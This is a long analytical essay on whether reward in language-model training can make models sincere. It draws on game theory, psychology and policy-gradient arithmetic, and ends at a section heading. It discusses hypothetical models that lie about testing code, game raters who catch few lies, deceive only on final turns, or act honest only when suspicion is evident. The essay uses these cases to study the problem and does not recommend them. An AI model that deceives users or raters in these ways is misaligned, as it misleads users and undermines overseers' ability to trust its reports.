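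Because reading people takes effort, Frank expected honest people and cheats to coexist. Suppose an honest person earns 4 with an honest partner and 0 with a cheat, and can tell them apart through scrutiny that reduces her earnings by 1. Scrutiny guarantees her 3. Once more than three quarters of people are honest, she earns more than 3 on average by picking a partner at random, so she stops checking and cheats begin to prosper. When the honest share falls below three quarters, she starts checking again. With these numbers, the population settles at about three honest people in four.

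Hoffman and colleagues mention another criticism, that a person could evolve to be in love today and defect tomorrow. A visible emotion is a commitment only if it lasts until the person is tempted to defect.

Frank's mechanism requires someone who chooses partners by character and can perceive it at least dimly. It does not require the partners to have met before or to meet again. A rater also chooses, but between answers, and text has no obvious equivalent of an involuntary signal such as a blush.

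### The envelope game

In Hoffman and colleagues' model, people earn trust through how they visibly make decisions, rather than through the emotions they show. For example, a colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper inspires more trust than one who first asks how long it is. The model, called the envelope game, has two players, such as a steward and the owner of an estate.

1. The steward receives an envelope containing the amount she could gain by cheating this time. It is a small amount t with probability s, and a large amount T otherwise.
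2. She opens the envelope or leaves it shut.
3. She cooperates or cheats.
4. The owner, who has seen whether she looked and what she did, stays or ends the relationship. If he stays, another round follows with probability w.

When the steward cooperates, she gets a and the owner gets b. When she cheats, she gets t if the temptation is small or T if it is large, and the owner loses h. Both t and T are larger than a, so within a single round she always gets more by cheating. The temptation is small with probability s, which is more than half. But the owner would still rather have no steward than one who cooperates when the temptation is small and cheats when it is large, because sb is less than (1 − s)h.

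An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on by changing alone. In one equilibrium, which always exists, the steward always cheats and the owner always leaves. Cooperation is possible in two ways. The steward may look, and cooperate whatever she finds, while the owner leaves only if she cheats. This is an equilibrium if

a/(1 − w) ≥ T.

Or she may cooperate without ever looking, while the owner leaves if she looks. This is an equilibrium if

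a/(1 − w) ≥ st + (1 − s)T.

The left side is what an honest steward expects to earn over the whole relationship, including the current round. If she looks and finds the large temptation, she resists it only if the relationship is worth at least T. If she doesn't look, she has to resist only the average temptation, which is smaller.

Suppose a and b are 1, t is 2, T is 12, h is 10 and s is 0.9, so the average temptation is 3. If w is 0.75, an honest relationship is worth 4 to the steward, which is enough to keep her honest if she never looks, but not if she looks and finds a temptation of 12. Cooperating without looking is an equilibrium when w is at least two thirds, while cooperating after looking requires w to be at least eleven twelfths.

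If w is zero, there is never another round. An honest steward then earns only a, which is less than both t and T, and so less than any average of them. Both conditions therefore always fail, and only mutual distrust remains. The owner can still leave, but the steward no longer loses anything when he does. This supports the objection from episodic reward, since training on separate episodes seems to correspond to a w of zero.

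The players do not have to reason this out. Hoffman and colleagues simulated two populations in which strategies that earned more became more common. They started from 10,000 random mixtures of strategies for each of 50 values of a, and after 1,000 generations the populations had settled into the outcomes that the conditions predict. The same mathematics describes natural selection and some kinds of learning and imitation, so habits of not looking could spread within a lifetime.

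Cooperating without looking resembles sincerity because neither depends on a fresh calculation. In the basic game, though, the steward ignores the size of the gain, whereas a sincere person ignores the odds of being caught. Hoffman and colleagues cover the second case with a variant in which the chance of another round varies and the steward learns it by looking. The variant suggests that people evolved or learned not to consider who is watching, so that others can rely on them when nobody is. In an experiment they cite, people cooperated more with those who had helped a third party believing that no one could repay the help.

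All of this assumes that a person cannot look without others noticing. Hoffman and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that gathering information often shows. People ask questions or hesitate, and deliberation slows their reactions, widens their pupils and raises their heart rate. But a steward who could steam the envelope open in private would keep the owner's trust and cheat whenever it benefited her, so Premise 4 holds only to the extent that the owner can notice that she looked.

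### Trust in a single encounter

*Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) changes the order of moves. The steward first decides whether to look. The owner sees her choice and either hires her or walks away, which leaves both with nothing. If he hires her, she cooperates or cheats once, and the game ends.

They also changed an assumption about the payoffs. The large temptation is still more than honest work pays, but the small one is now less, so honesty is usually in the steward's interest anyway. With h as the owner's loss when she gives in to a large temptation, she cooperates without looking if

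(T − a)/(T − t) ≤ s < h/(b + h).

If a and b are 1, t is 0, T is 6 and h is 10, the steward cooperates without looking when between about 83 and 91 percent of temptations are small. Below that range, large temptations are so common that she would cheat even without looking, so the owner walks away. Above it, they are rare enough that he will hire a steward who looks and accept being cheated occasionally. The range is wider when the temptations that gain her most also hurt him most.

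So a single encounter can support a policy of not looking. Cooperation failed in the original game at w = 0 because cheating gave the steward a higher payoff than honesty in every round, so only the prospect of future rounds could deter her. In the one-off game, honesty gives her a higher payoff on average, and the owner sees how she makes decisions before choosing whether to trust her. Hilbe and colleagues also found that cooperation without looking could emerge through imitation in a population that began with only cheats and owners who refused to deal with them.

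For AI training, this makes the judge a bigger concern than the lack of future interaction. Training could reward honesty within a single episode in most cases. But a rater who sees only the finished answer cannot see how the model produced it, just as the owner cannot see whether the steward opened the envelope.

### People who help without calculating

Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, tested whether people use such signals. In one experiment, participants could choose whether to learn the precise cost of cooperating before they decided. In the other, the researchers recorded how long participants considered the cost. In both, participants calculated less when others could see how they decided. Those who cooperated without calculating were trusted more than those who calculated first, and were also more trustworthy.

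Jordan and colleagues conclude that people cooperate without calculating partly to signal trustworthiness, and not just to save mental effort. Their results support premise 4, since not calculating was informative about a person's character. But some participants evidently calculated less in public for show, since a person with a settled disposition would calculate no more in private than in public. The signal is therefore open to good acting.

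Unreflective behaviour is not always generous, either. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* (2016) found that extreme time pressure and mental fatigue made people more self-regarding. One explanation it offers is that people apply their everyday cooperative habits to an unfamiliar laboratory game only if they notice that it resembles everyday life, which may take some effort.

### Generosity to strangers

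Premise 5 may not depend on premise 4. *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity in one-shot encounters* (Delton, Krasnow and colleagues, 2011) uses a model to explain why people are generous even when they don't benefit from it, without assuming that anyone reads motives. The argument that instinctive honour was easier to evolve than precise calculation doesn't assume this either.

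People in anonymous laboratory games give money to strangers they will never meet again. This puzzled theorists, who had assumed that the best policy in a one-off encounter is to defect. Delton and colleagues point out that nobody can be certain an encounter is one-off, because two people may meet again as long as both are alive. Someone who wrongly assumes they won't meet the other person again may lose years of mutual help, whereas the opposite mistake wastes only one act of kindness.

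They simulated populations of 500 agents over 10,000 generations. Each agent played a prisoner's dilemma with a partner, either for a single round or repeatedly. It received an imperfect clue about which kind of game it was in, and either defected throughout or played tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. Third parties could not observe or respond to these games, so reputation played no part.

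In one set of simulations, agents used the clue to form the best possible belief about whether an encounter was one-off. The probability that they would cooperate despite believing it was one-off started near zero and then evolved. An agent that cooperated lost 1 unit of payoff, and its partner gained 3. Half of all encounters were one-off, and agents who judged an encounter to be one-off were wrong only 16 percent of the time. They still evolved to cooperate in 87 percent of the encounters they judged to be one-off when longer relationships averaged 5 rounds, and in 96 percent when the average was 10.

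A rough calculation shows why. With a partner who reciprocates, ten rounds of cooperation earn a net 20, while defecting earns 3 once. Mistakenly defecting therefore loses 17, while mistakenly cooperating loses 1. If the chance of a longer relationship is 16 percent, the expected gain from cooperating is 0.16 × 17, or about 2.7, and the expected loss is 0.84 × 1, or 0.84.

In a second set of simulations, agents always acted on their beliefs, and the amount of evidence they required before cooperating evolved instead. They became so reluctant to conclude that an encounter was one-off that they cooperated in about 60 percent of one-off encounters and defected in only 1 percent of repeated ones. The general result also held when agents sometimes defected by accident and a single defection ended cooperation for good.

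Like sincere people, these agents cooperate even when they believe they will gain nothing by it. Delton and colleagues expect a similar effect on behaviour that seems unobserved. A person who thinks nobody is watching may be wrong, and being caught can harm them far more than one more honest act would.

The generosity still depends on some encounters being repeated. If none were, the 16 percent would be zero, and cooperating would always lose 1. The generosity also weakened as the clues improved. When agents who judged an encounter to be one-off were wrong only 7 percent of the time, and longer relationships averaged 10 rounds, those agents cooperated 47 percent of the time. On this explanation, people are honest with strangers because their ancestors so often met people again, so the objection stands. Uncertainty about being caught could still encourage honesty within a single episode, but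 only if the penalty for a caught lie is much larger than the gain from an undetected one, and the rater in the opening example can give only one low score.

The model also assumes that an agent that defects at the first meeting keeps defecting. If partners forgave easily, the agent could start cooperating if there was a second meeting, and would lose little by having defected at the first. Forgiveness therefore weakens the case for being generous to strangers.

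### If groups rather than repetition made people honest

Other researchers explain one-off generosity without appealing to repeated dealings. Ernst Fehr, Herbert Gintis and others describe "strong reciprocity", people's willingness to cooperate and to punish cheats even when doing so harms their own interests and can bring them no later benefit. One proposed origin is cultural group selection. Groups with norms of honesty and mutual help may prosper, win conflicts and attract imitators, so these norms spread even if an honest member does worse than a cheat in the same group. People may also have evolved a readiness to learn and follow their group's norms, whatever they are.

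Zefferman, in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-shot Cooperation*, recreated Delton and colleagues' model and argued that it shows the benefits of such a "norm psychology" instead. Delton and Krasnow (2014) replied in a commentary that his work independently replicated theirs. The dispute is partly about which strategies a fair model should include, and simulations alone cannot settle what happened in human prehistory.

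If group selection explains human sincerity, the objection loses much of its basis, because repeated dealings between individuals did not make humans sincere. The hopeful argument about AI loses its basis too, since rewarding models for appearing trustworthy gives less reason to expect sincerity if judges who rewarded the same appearance in humans did not make them sincere. Training would need some counterpart to competing groups or inherited norms, and the closest may be the human text that models learn from.

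The two explanations also overlap. In many versions of cultural group selection, members maintain their group's norms by watching, criticising and punishing one another, and selection then favours the groups whose norms work best. Repetition and gossip would still matter because they help maintain those norms.

### How sincere people turned out to be

Whichever explanation is right, the result was only partial sincerity. Burton-Chellew and West found that contestants on the television show cooperated less as the stakes rose. Concern for reputation did not prevent this, even though a large audience was watching. A person who becomes dishonest when the stakes are high enough is not fully sincere, though they may be honest enough for most dealings if only very high stakes have this effect.

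In experiments published in 1997, the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues had each student privately assign two tasks, one to herself and one to another participant. One task offered a chance to win raffle tickets and the other was dull. The experimenters told students that most people think it fairest to give both participants an equal chance at the better task, and supplied a coin. About half the students tossed it. Roughly nine in ten of those who did still gave themselves the better task, although an honest toss would have given it to only about half of them. Those who didn't toss the coin took the better task about as often.

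Batson called this moral hypocrisy, the wish to appear moral while avoiding the sacrifices of being moral. The students who tossed the coin had no audience, so they seem to have wanted to appear fair to themselves. In a later experiment, only about half of the students who tossed the coin in front of a mirror kept the better task. The groups were small, but the pattern fits Heintz and colleagues' proposal that people want to be able to judge themselves favourably.

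A person may also remove the signs of lying by coming to believe the lie. William von Hippel and Robert Trivers argue in *The Evolution and Psychology of Self-Deception* (2011) that people deceive themselves to deceive others better. A seller who believes his horse is sound shows no nerves and has no hidden truth to keep track of. If the horse goes lame, the buyer will also be less angry about an honest mistake than about fraud.

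This complicates premise 4. Judges who become better at spotting conscious deceit favour not only sincere people but also people who believe whatever it suits them to say. The seller believes what he says, but the buyer still gets a lame horse. Better detection of insincerity may therefore not make statements more accurate, so there is reason to check them against the facts too. The theory is hard to test, because someone with a convenient false belief may simply be mistaken.

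### Other ways to earn trust

Nate Soares argues against expecting niceness in AI largely because a mind could earn trust in other ways. He supposes that caring about others helped human ancestors win trust and form alliances, and so have more children. He lists three alternatives to partly adopting other people's values: having a history of honesty and a reputation for it, having a mind that others can read, and merging completely with potential allies.

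The argument is weaker against sincerity than against kindness. An AI has to behave honestly to build a record of honesty, although, like the swindler, it might do so without sincere motives. Honesty of that kind lasts only while somebody keeps the record and the AI has a future to protect. If the objection is right, episodic training provides neither, so a model, like a stranger, could not earn trust this way during training.

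If judges could see a model planning a lie, they would not need its track record, and pretending would gain the model little even in a single episode. The model might still be honest only because honesty currently served its aims, but the judges would see that too and could limit their trust. Soares's second alternative therefore does not depend on repetition, but it requires judges to read minds far better than neighbours can.

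Soares also argues that human kindness depends on details of human brains. People may use the same mental machinery to model others as to model themselves, so that imagining another person's pain is painful. An AI built differently might respond to the same rewards by developing something other than kindness. An AI that reflects on its motives might also decide that its kindness was only a tool, and replace it with another tool that serves the same purpose.

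Readers of his post replied that developers do not have to rerun evolution, because engineers could study how kindness works in human minds and build something similar. Another reply was that an AI which already valued other people's welfare would try to resolve its inner conflicts without giving up that value. That helps only if the value takes hold before the AI begins revising itself. Sincerity may be easier to preserve, because saying what one believes involves fewer settings than kindness, which includes how far to adopt another person's aims and how long to be patient. But an AI that had learned sincerity only because it earned rewards could see it, too, as a dispensable tool.

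### Approval Reward and imagined onlookers

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, proposes a mechanism that Soares leaves unspecified. Byrnes, who works on the safety of possible future AI modelled on the brain, thinks the brain has an inborn reward system that makes eating when hungry pleasant and pain unpleasant. One part of it, which he calls Approval Reward, responds to other people's feelings about oneself. It makes a person feel good when a friend who is paying attention to her seems pleased with her, and bad when the friend seems displeased.

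The response then spreads to situations where the friend is absent and she only imagines what he would think. The villager who finds a neighbour's purse on an empty road may feel proud as he imagines her approval, and the pride rewards him before he returns it. Byrnes thinks this happens to most people thousands of times a day. It would explain why they take pride in following norms when nobody is watching.

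He contrasts this with rewarding a robot from outside, where someone secretly presses a reward button whenever they notice the robot following a rule. Byrnes expects the robot to learn a "desire to be noticed following the rules" and to remain ready to deceive. The person with the button can respond only to behaviour they notice. Approval Reward responds to a person's own thoughts, including the thought of deceiving a friend, so a liar can't hide his plan from it even if he hides it from the friend.

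If this is right, repetition is not the crucial difference. A trainer who watched the same robot for twenty years and remembered everything would still reward only what he noticed. He would catch more lies than a stranger, but the robot could still learn to care about being noticed. And a reward that responded to the robot's thoughts might teach it to value honesty even if each episode were separate. Repeated dealings could then explain why humans evolved Approval Reward, even though the mechanism could work without them.

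The account is speculative. Byrnes traces Approval Reward to small groups of cells in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, but their existence is a hypothesis. Experiments on the feeling of being watched are only loosely relevant. *Images of Eyes Enhance Investments in a Real-Life Public Good* found that pictures of eyes made people contribute more, and notes that other studies had mixed results. *A positive effect of flowers rather than eye images* (Raihani and Bshary, 2012) found that people in an online experiment shared more money after seeing flowers than after seeing eyes. Approval Reward could still exist even if pictures of eyes had no effect, since an imagined friend may matter more than a picture.

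A reader of Byrnes's post objected that an internal judge can be gamed. Byrnes replied that he too had strong concerns about whether Approval Reward would work in a highly capable AI. Another reader described gaming their own judge by replacing the imagined person whose approval mattered with a fictional character who approved of more selfish conduct, after which they began to feel proud of self-serving acts.

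In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes (2026) examines a deeper objection through a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist suspects that honesty depends on a slim chance of being caught. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures being found out and feeling ashamed. On the pessimist's view, a mind powerful enough to make discovery practically impossible would have no such picture to restrain it.

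The optimist replies that this picture of being caught is not really a prediction. Byrnes worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person would hardly mind, yet he is comfortable disagreeing in public with people who will think less of him for it. He dreads failing to be honest, because honesty is part of how he sees himself. He concludes that some such motives can survive extreme differences in power, but only if they develop in the right way.

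Byrnes is less hopeful about learning honesty from approval alone. A speaker who seems honest gets a good reaction immediately, whether or not she is honest, so a system that learns from reactions will probably learn to seem honest first. He prefers to start from a non-social drive. Someone who hates being confused and enjoys understanding things may come to admire people who explain things clearly and truthfully, and then take pride in doing the same. He admits this would be a convoluted way to design an honest machine.

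The dialogue does not settle whether pride in one's virtues needs repeated interaction to last. The pessimist says it fades without occasional real encounters in which others approve or catch a lie, and points out that people start to behave badly when they are isolated or have unchecked power. The optimist doubts that the need is absolute and suggests that designers might be able to remove it from an AI. If the pessimist is right, an internal reward for honesty would still need some continuing contact with judges who could expose a lie, though far less than a village provides.

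## What a training episode is and what its reward can teach

The objection from episodic reward depends on whether a bad result in one episode can count against a lie the model told in an earlier one. For the simplest kind of episode, the formula that adjusts the model's parameters shows that it can't. Longer episodes complicate the answer, because more of a lie's consequences fall inside them.

### One prompt, one answer, one score

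The simplest episode contains a single answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the "bandit environment" used to train InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed users' instructions. In each episode, the model receives a random customer prompt and responds, the reward model scores the response, and the episode ends. OpenAI had about 31,000 prompts for this stage. Because the prompts were drawn at random, nothing the model said in one episode affected which prompt came next.

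Unlike a villager with no future, the model nearly always gets another prompt, so d in the inequality for honesty is close to 1. But v, the amount a liar stands to lose from each later dealing, is zero here, because a lie changes neither the next prompt nor the way the reward model scores the next answer. A long series of such episodes therefore deters lying no better than a single one.

Single-answer episodes are still in use. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) defines a language model's trajectory, the stretch of behaviour that earns a reward, as one response to one prompt.

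### The policy gradient, term by term

Reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters in the direction that raises the average reward. For single answers, this direction is the average, over prompts and answers, of

(R − b) · ∇ log π(y | x).

Researchers call it the policy gradient. Here x is the prompt, y is an answer the model has just written, and π(y | x) is the probability the model gives that answer. The symbol ∇ stands for a list of numbers, one per parameter, showing how to change each parameter to raise the quantity after it, here the logarithm of the answer's probability. R is the reward, and b is a reference score called the baseline. The algorithm makes an answer more probable if it scores above the baseline and less probable if it scores below, with larger changes for scores further from the baseline.

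The baseline reduces noise and, provided it does not depend on the answer, leaves the average direction unchanged. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so making one answer more likely makes the others less likely, and the effects of adding the same amount to every reward cancel out. The baseline reduces noise most when it equals the expected reward for that prompt. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) describes two substitutes that take little computation: the average of all rewards so far in training, and the average score of other answers to the same prompt.

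Suppose the model answers the coding request from the opening example four times. In three answers it claims to have tested the code when it has not. The rater believes two of these claims, which score 1 each, and catches the third, which scores −1. The fourth answer admits that the model ran no test, and scores 0.4. Each believed lie scores 0.87 above the average of the other three answers, the caught lie scores 1.8 below, and the admission scores 0.07 above. The differences for the three lies add up to −0.07, so the update slightly favours honesty.

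Each of these four answers is a separate episode, and its score affects the other three only through the baseline. Earlier episodes can also affect the baseline, raising or lowering the score an answer has to beat. But no term multiplies ∇ log π(y | x) for this answer by the reward of a later episode. If the user discovers next week that nobody tested the code, that discovery does not lower the probability of the lie.

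The formula also treats the whole answer as one action. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its successive words, so a high score makes every word more likely. If an answer pairs good code with a false claim about testing, and the rater misses the false claim, training makes both more likely. Training can separate the two only by comparing many answers, because claims that tend to lower the score appear more often in low-scoring answers.

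Ahmadian and colleagues defend this coarse treatment because the reward model scores only complete answers, not individual words. They found that basic policy gradient methods had win rates 3.2 to 20.3 percent higher than PPO, the more elaborate algorithm behind InstructGPT. The simple formula is therefore close to what works in practice.

### When reward favours deception

With the same scores, training favours deception whenever the rater catches fewer than 30 percent of deceptions. If the rater detects a deception with probability p, deception earns −1 with probability p and 1 otherwise, which averages 1 − 2p. An honest admission earns 0.4, and 1 − 2p is more than 0.4 when p is below 0.3.

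This is the inequality for honesty when the only deterrent is an immediate penalty. A successful deception gains 0.6 more than an admission, and getting caught loses 2, so honesty is at least as rewarding as deception when 2p is at least 0.6.

If a caught deception also reduced reward by 0.1 in each of ten later episodes, and training attributed those losses to the deception, getting caught would reduce total reward by 3 instead of 2. Deception would then average 1 − 3p, and the threshold would fall to 20 percent.

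| Chance of detection | Average reward for deception, this episode only | Average reward with later losses carried back |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.1 |

With these numbers, the lack of a link between episodes matters only if the rater catches between 20 and 30 percent of deceptions. A rater who catches fewer would reward deception even if episodes were linked, and one who catches more would reward honesty even if they weren't.

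The developer could also reach the 20 percent threshold without linking episodes, by scoring a caught deception −2 instead of −1. If the rater catches only one deception in twenty, getting caught would have to reduce total reward by 12. Losing 0.1 in each of a hundred later episodes, on top of the original loss of 2, would be enough, and so would a single score of −11.

But a developer who uses a reward model can't freely choose such penalties. Ouyang and colleagues trained theirs on raters' comparisons, so the difference between two scores represents the log odds that a rater prefers the higher-scoring answer. A gap of 2 means raters prefer that answer about 88 percent of the time, and a gap of 3 means about 95 percent. A gap of 12 would mean raters almost never disagree. A developer who wants a heavier penalty for lying has to add it separately, and that penalty will also apply to honest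 answers that the rater mistakes for lies.

The threshold shows which way training pushes the model, but not how far. Ouyang et al. and Ahmadian et al. also subtract a penalty when the model drifts from the way it wrote before reinforcement learning. If only two answers were possible, training with this penalty would settle where the odds of deception equal the original odds multiplied by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is the average advantage of deception over honesty and β is the weight of the penalty.

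If a model originally deceives in one of every hundred answers and β is 0.1, then 20 percent detection gives a Δ of 0.2, and the model ends up deceiving about 7 percent of the time. Lowering detection to 10 percent raises Δ to 0.4 and the rate of deception to about 36 percent. Without the penalty, the model would end up deceiving every time in both cases. Honest habits from earlier training can therefore survive a reward that favours deception, but they weaken as the advantage of lying grows.

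### Why a judge with memory is not enough

Suppose the developer now has the raters keep a file on the model and, whenever they catch a lie, take 0.1 off the score of each of its next ten answers. The threshold stays at 30 percent, even though this resembles the arrangement that lowered it to 20 percent.

In each of the ten later episodes, the model loses 0.1 whatever it says. The deduction works like a change in the baseline, so it cancels out on average. If the algorithm compares several answers to the same prompt and the rater marks them all down equally, it cancels out completely. The lie that caused the deduction belongs to an earlier episode, so the update does not penalize it, and training does not teach the model to protect its record.

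Joe Carlsmith gives a starker example in *Scheming AIs* (2023). Each day an agent can either take a reward of 1 for itself or give a reward of 10 to the next day's agent. An agent that always gives earns 10 a day, compared with 1 for an agent that always takes. But the training algorithm treats each day as an episode, and within a day taking earns the agent 1 more than giving, whether or not it received the 10. Krueger and colleagues (2020) tested simple agents in a game of this kind, and Carlsmith reports that those trained with ordinary policy gradients learned to take.

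Carlsmith says his understanding of this result is hazy. He wonders whether an agent that starts the day with an unexpected 10 might strengthen whatever policy led to such days. Under the plain formula above, the argument about baselines shows that the effect of the 10 cancels out on average, because it arrives before today's choice and adds the same amount to both options. Krueger and colleagues found that some other training methods could learn to give, so the result depends on the algorithm as well as the game.

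For this reason Carlsmith separates the "intuitive episode", which is what developers call an episode, from the "incentivized episode", the period after an action over which training directly penalises the model for ignoring consequences. The incentivized episode can't be longer than the training run. If training runs from January to July, no gradient can respond to an action's effects in August. The incentivized episode may also be much shorter than the run, and the raters' file doesn't lengthen it.

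*Scheming AIs* points out that if a supervisor is extremely good at predicting what an action will lead to, the gradient can reflect consequences that have not happened yet. A rater who catches the false claim about testing could estimate the trouble it would cause over the coming year and deduct that from the episode's reward. This has the same result as memory with credit carried back, but only for lies the rater notices at the time.

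Memory can also help by making the rater harder to fool. Suppose a rater usually catches 20 percent of lies, but after catching one she checks the next ten answers carefully and catches 60 percent. In those ten episodes a lie scores −0.2 on average, below the 0.4 for an admission. If half of all answers get the careful check, she catches 40 percent of lies overall, and training favours honesty. The neighbour who has watched the villager for twenty years has this advantage too. Closer scrutiny works in training because it lowers the score of the answer that contains the lie. But if the prompt reveals that the rater is suspicious, the model may learn to be honest only when it is under suspicion.

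A model might also care about its record without having learned to from rewards, because Carlsmith suggests that goals may not come with time limits by default. He adds that training will penalise a goal without a time limit whenever it leads the model to give up reward within the episode. If deception is detected 25 percent of the time, a model that counted its later losses would value deception at 0.25 and prefer the admission. But deception averages 0.5 within the episode, so training would still push the model towards lying.

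For natural selection, an episode is roughly a whole lifetime. How well a disposition to lie spreads depends on how many surviving children liars have over their lives. The villager's forty coins affect that number, and so does the harvest he loses because nobody will lend him seed. Selection works without tracing the lost harvest to a particular lie, because the villager has the same disposition throughout his life. He can also work out why his neighbours refuse him. Training on single answers provides neither way of connecting the loss to lying.

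### Rewards that return through other people's opinions

A longer episode lets training connect a lie with its later consequences, but the algorithm still has to learn the connection. The problem Lin and colleagues found with gossip arose within a single episode. In their main experiment, one learner plays with two partners with fixed strategies. At each step, a donor chooses how much to give, from 0 to 1. A full gift lowers the donor's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 10. The recipient then rates the donor, and the rating becomes part of the donor's public history.

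One partner never gives, and the other gives more when its own reputation and the recipient's are both good. To do well, the learner has to give selectively, building a good reputation with the conditional partner without wasting gifts on the other. It must also rate the two differently, because the conditional partner becomes more generous as its own reputation improves. The learner starts with random networks, has no built-in link between a high rating and approval, and learns only from its payoffs.

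The three standard methods that treated everyone alike earned between 69 and 80 percent of the payoff from full cooperation. None found a selective rule in any of its ten runs. The researchers reran one of the methods with more training, and it did no better.

Every consequence fell inside the episode, so these methods could in principle have credited an act for its later effects. But they received only the resulting rewards, which mixed those effects with everything else that had happened.

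The researchers' own method, the reciprocity gradient, uses a model of the partners to calculate how a slightly larger gift would change the ratings, the partners' later gifts and finally the learner's reward. With this method, the learner learned both to give and to rate selectively in all 20 runs.

When each pair of agents met only once per episode in each role, so that only reputation connected their encounters, the method's payoff fell from 99 to 79 percent of the full-cooperation level. Ratings became constant, though the agents still gave selectively.

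The method also depended on exploration. In a separate test, the partners followed Stern Judging, the norm that penalises anyone who helps a cheat. The learner at first found a selective policy in only one run out of three. A learner that nearly always cooperates rarely sees how others treat someone with a bad reputation. With 100 initial episodes of random behaviour, noisier play and longer training, it succeeded in seven runs out of ten.

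Earlier work suggests the same. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment by Anastassacos and colleagues in which learners could see public reputation labels. Even with these labels, the learners began to cooperate only when some players with fixed strategies steered the rest, or when each learner earned a bonus for doing well against a copy of itself.

These were small networks. A language model has an advantage over them because it was trained on many stories about liars whom nobody trusts any more, so it doesn't have to discover by trial and error that losing trust does a liar harm. Still, the experiments suggest that putting a lie's consequences inside the episode may not be enough for reward to teach honesty.

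### Conversations

Later turns in a conversation can expose a lie, but many training methods ignore what happens after a reply. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, say that most methods of learning from human preferences treat every task as a single turn. To train on a recorded conversation, these methods use everything before the final reply as the prompt and train only that reply.

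Suppose the model falsely claims in its second reply that it tested the code, and in the fifth message the user complains that the code crashes. In single-turn training, the episode is only the model's answer to that complaint, however long the conversation. Training can teach the model to respond well to the complaint, but it cannot make the model less likely to tell the earlier lie, because the second reply is now part of the prompt.

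In multi-turn training, the reward covers the whole conversation. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the corresponding formula for a sequence of actions. With the baseline included, the contribution of the action at step t is

(r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_T − b) · ∇ log π(a_t | s_t).

Here a_t is the action, such as a reply, and s_t is everything that came before it. The sum covers the rewards r from the current step to T, the last step in the episode. It leaves out earlier rewards because the action could not have affected them. A lie at step 2 can therefore lower the reward at step 5 or at the end, but the sum does not include any consequences after T.

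To estimate the effect of an early reply, Gao and colleagues pick a turn at random, have the model write two different replies, and continue the conversation from each one to the end. They then train the model on the difference between the two final rewards. In the coding example, the model claims in one reply that it tested the code and admits in the other that it did not. If the user runs into trouble only after the false claim, the difference in rewards counts against that reply.

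They trained a model with 8 billion parameters this way, using a 70-billion-parameter model to play the user. The smaller model outperformed the larger one on long conversations. They measured conversation quality rather than honesty, so the result shows that training can assign credit across turns, but not that it makes a model less deceptive.

Even a small chance of discovery adds up over a conversation. If the user has a 5 percent chance of noticing the lie at each turn, the chance in a single turn is far below the 30 percent needed to favour honesty. After seven turns, the chance that the user has noticed at least once is 1 − 0.95⁷, or just over 30 percent. If the final score takes the discovery into account, training then favours the admission, even if nobody remembers the model from one conversation to the next.

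But the reward for a longer episode also reflects the later benefits of lying. Suppose the false claim wins the user's confidence, so that a conversation in which it goes unnoticed scores 2 instead of 1. Deception then averages 2 − 3p, and training favours it unless the user discovers more than 53 percent of lies. If the chance of discovery is 5 percent per turn, reaching that level takes fifteen turns. The swindler who repays small loans for ten years is an extreme case. If an episode included both the small loans and the large one, and nobody caught him before the episode ended, the reward would strengthen the whole scheme.

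The final turn remains a weak point. The user has no later turn in which to discover a lie told there, so training treats it much like a single answer. Gao and colleagues describe conversations with a fixed number of turns. A model that could tell which turn was the last might learn to be honest early and lie at the end, much as people in repeated games stop cooperating near a known last round. Conversations of unpredictable length would make that harder to learn.

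### Long tasks, memory and live feedback

Agentic tasks extend the episode further and can last hours before the model receives a score. An early lie lowers the reward only if it affects the result that the judge checks. If the model falsely records that a component passed its tests and then builds on it, the finished program may fail, and the reward will be lower. If the model falsely tells the user that it has read the whole manual, the program may work anyway. If the judge checks only the program, the run will be rewarded, and training will strengthen the false statement along with everything else the model did.

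Even when the lie affects the result, the evidence against it is weak. Suppose a task takes a thousand steps and receives one score at the end. The model succeeds in 60 percent of runs without the lie and 50 percent with it. Half of the runs with the lie still succeed, and each success reinforces it. It takes about 200 runs of each kind for the difference to reach twice its standard error. Large-scale training can gather that many, but a judge comparing the model's statements with a log of its actions could penalise the lie in a single run.

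Persistent memory lets a model save notes in one session and read them in the next, so the sessions share a history, as dealings between neighbours do. But if training scores each session separately and passes no reward back, the situation is the same as in Carlsmith's game. A lie that the model saves in its notes on Monday may ruin its work on Tuesday. Tuesday's low score will then teach the model to check its notes or cope with bad ones, but it won't reduce the reward for Monday's lie. To penalise the lie for the later loss, the developer has to treat both sessions as one episode or pass Tuesday's reward back to Monday in some other way.

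The notes can also make lying less rewarding within a session. If the judge can read them, he can compare what the model says today with what it wrote yesterday and catch contradictions that a single answer would not reveal. As with the suspicious rater, a lie is then more likely to be caught while today's answer can still lose reward.

Training on live feedback adds judges who are affected by the model's answers. *Scheming AIs* assumes that developers will keep sampling conversations after a model's release, assigning them rewards and using them to update the model. Unlike a hired rater, a user may rely on an answer for weeks, come back angry and give the model a low rating, so users resemble the villager's neighbour more than any other judges in training do.

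Her memory still doesn't change what the reward teaches if the update applies each rating only to the conversation in which she gave it. Suppose the model falsely says on Monday that the code was tested, and she rates that conversation highly. On Friday she discovers that nobody tested it and gives Friday's conversation a low rating. Monday's high rating still reinforces the lie, while the low rating makes the model less likely to repeat what it said on Friday, even if that was an honest apology. An early lie lowers the model's reward only if she discovers it before rating that conversation, or if the developer lets her change the rating later.

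## Changing raters and reward models as judges

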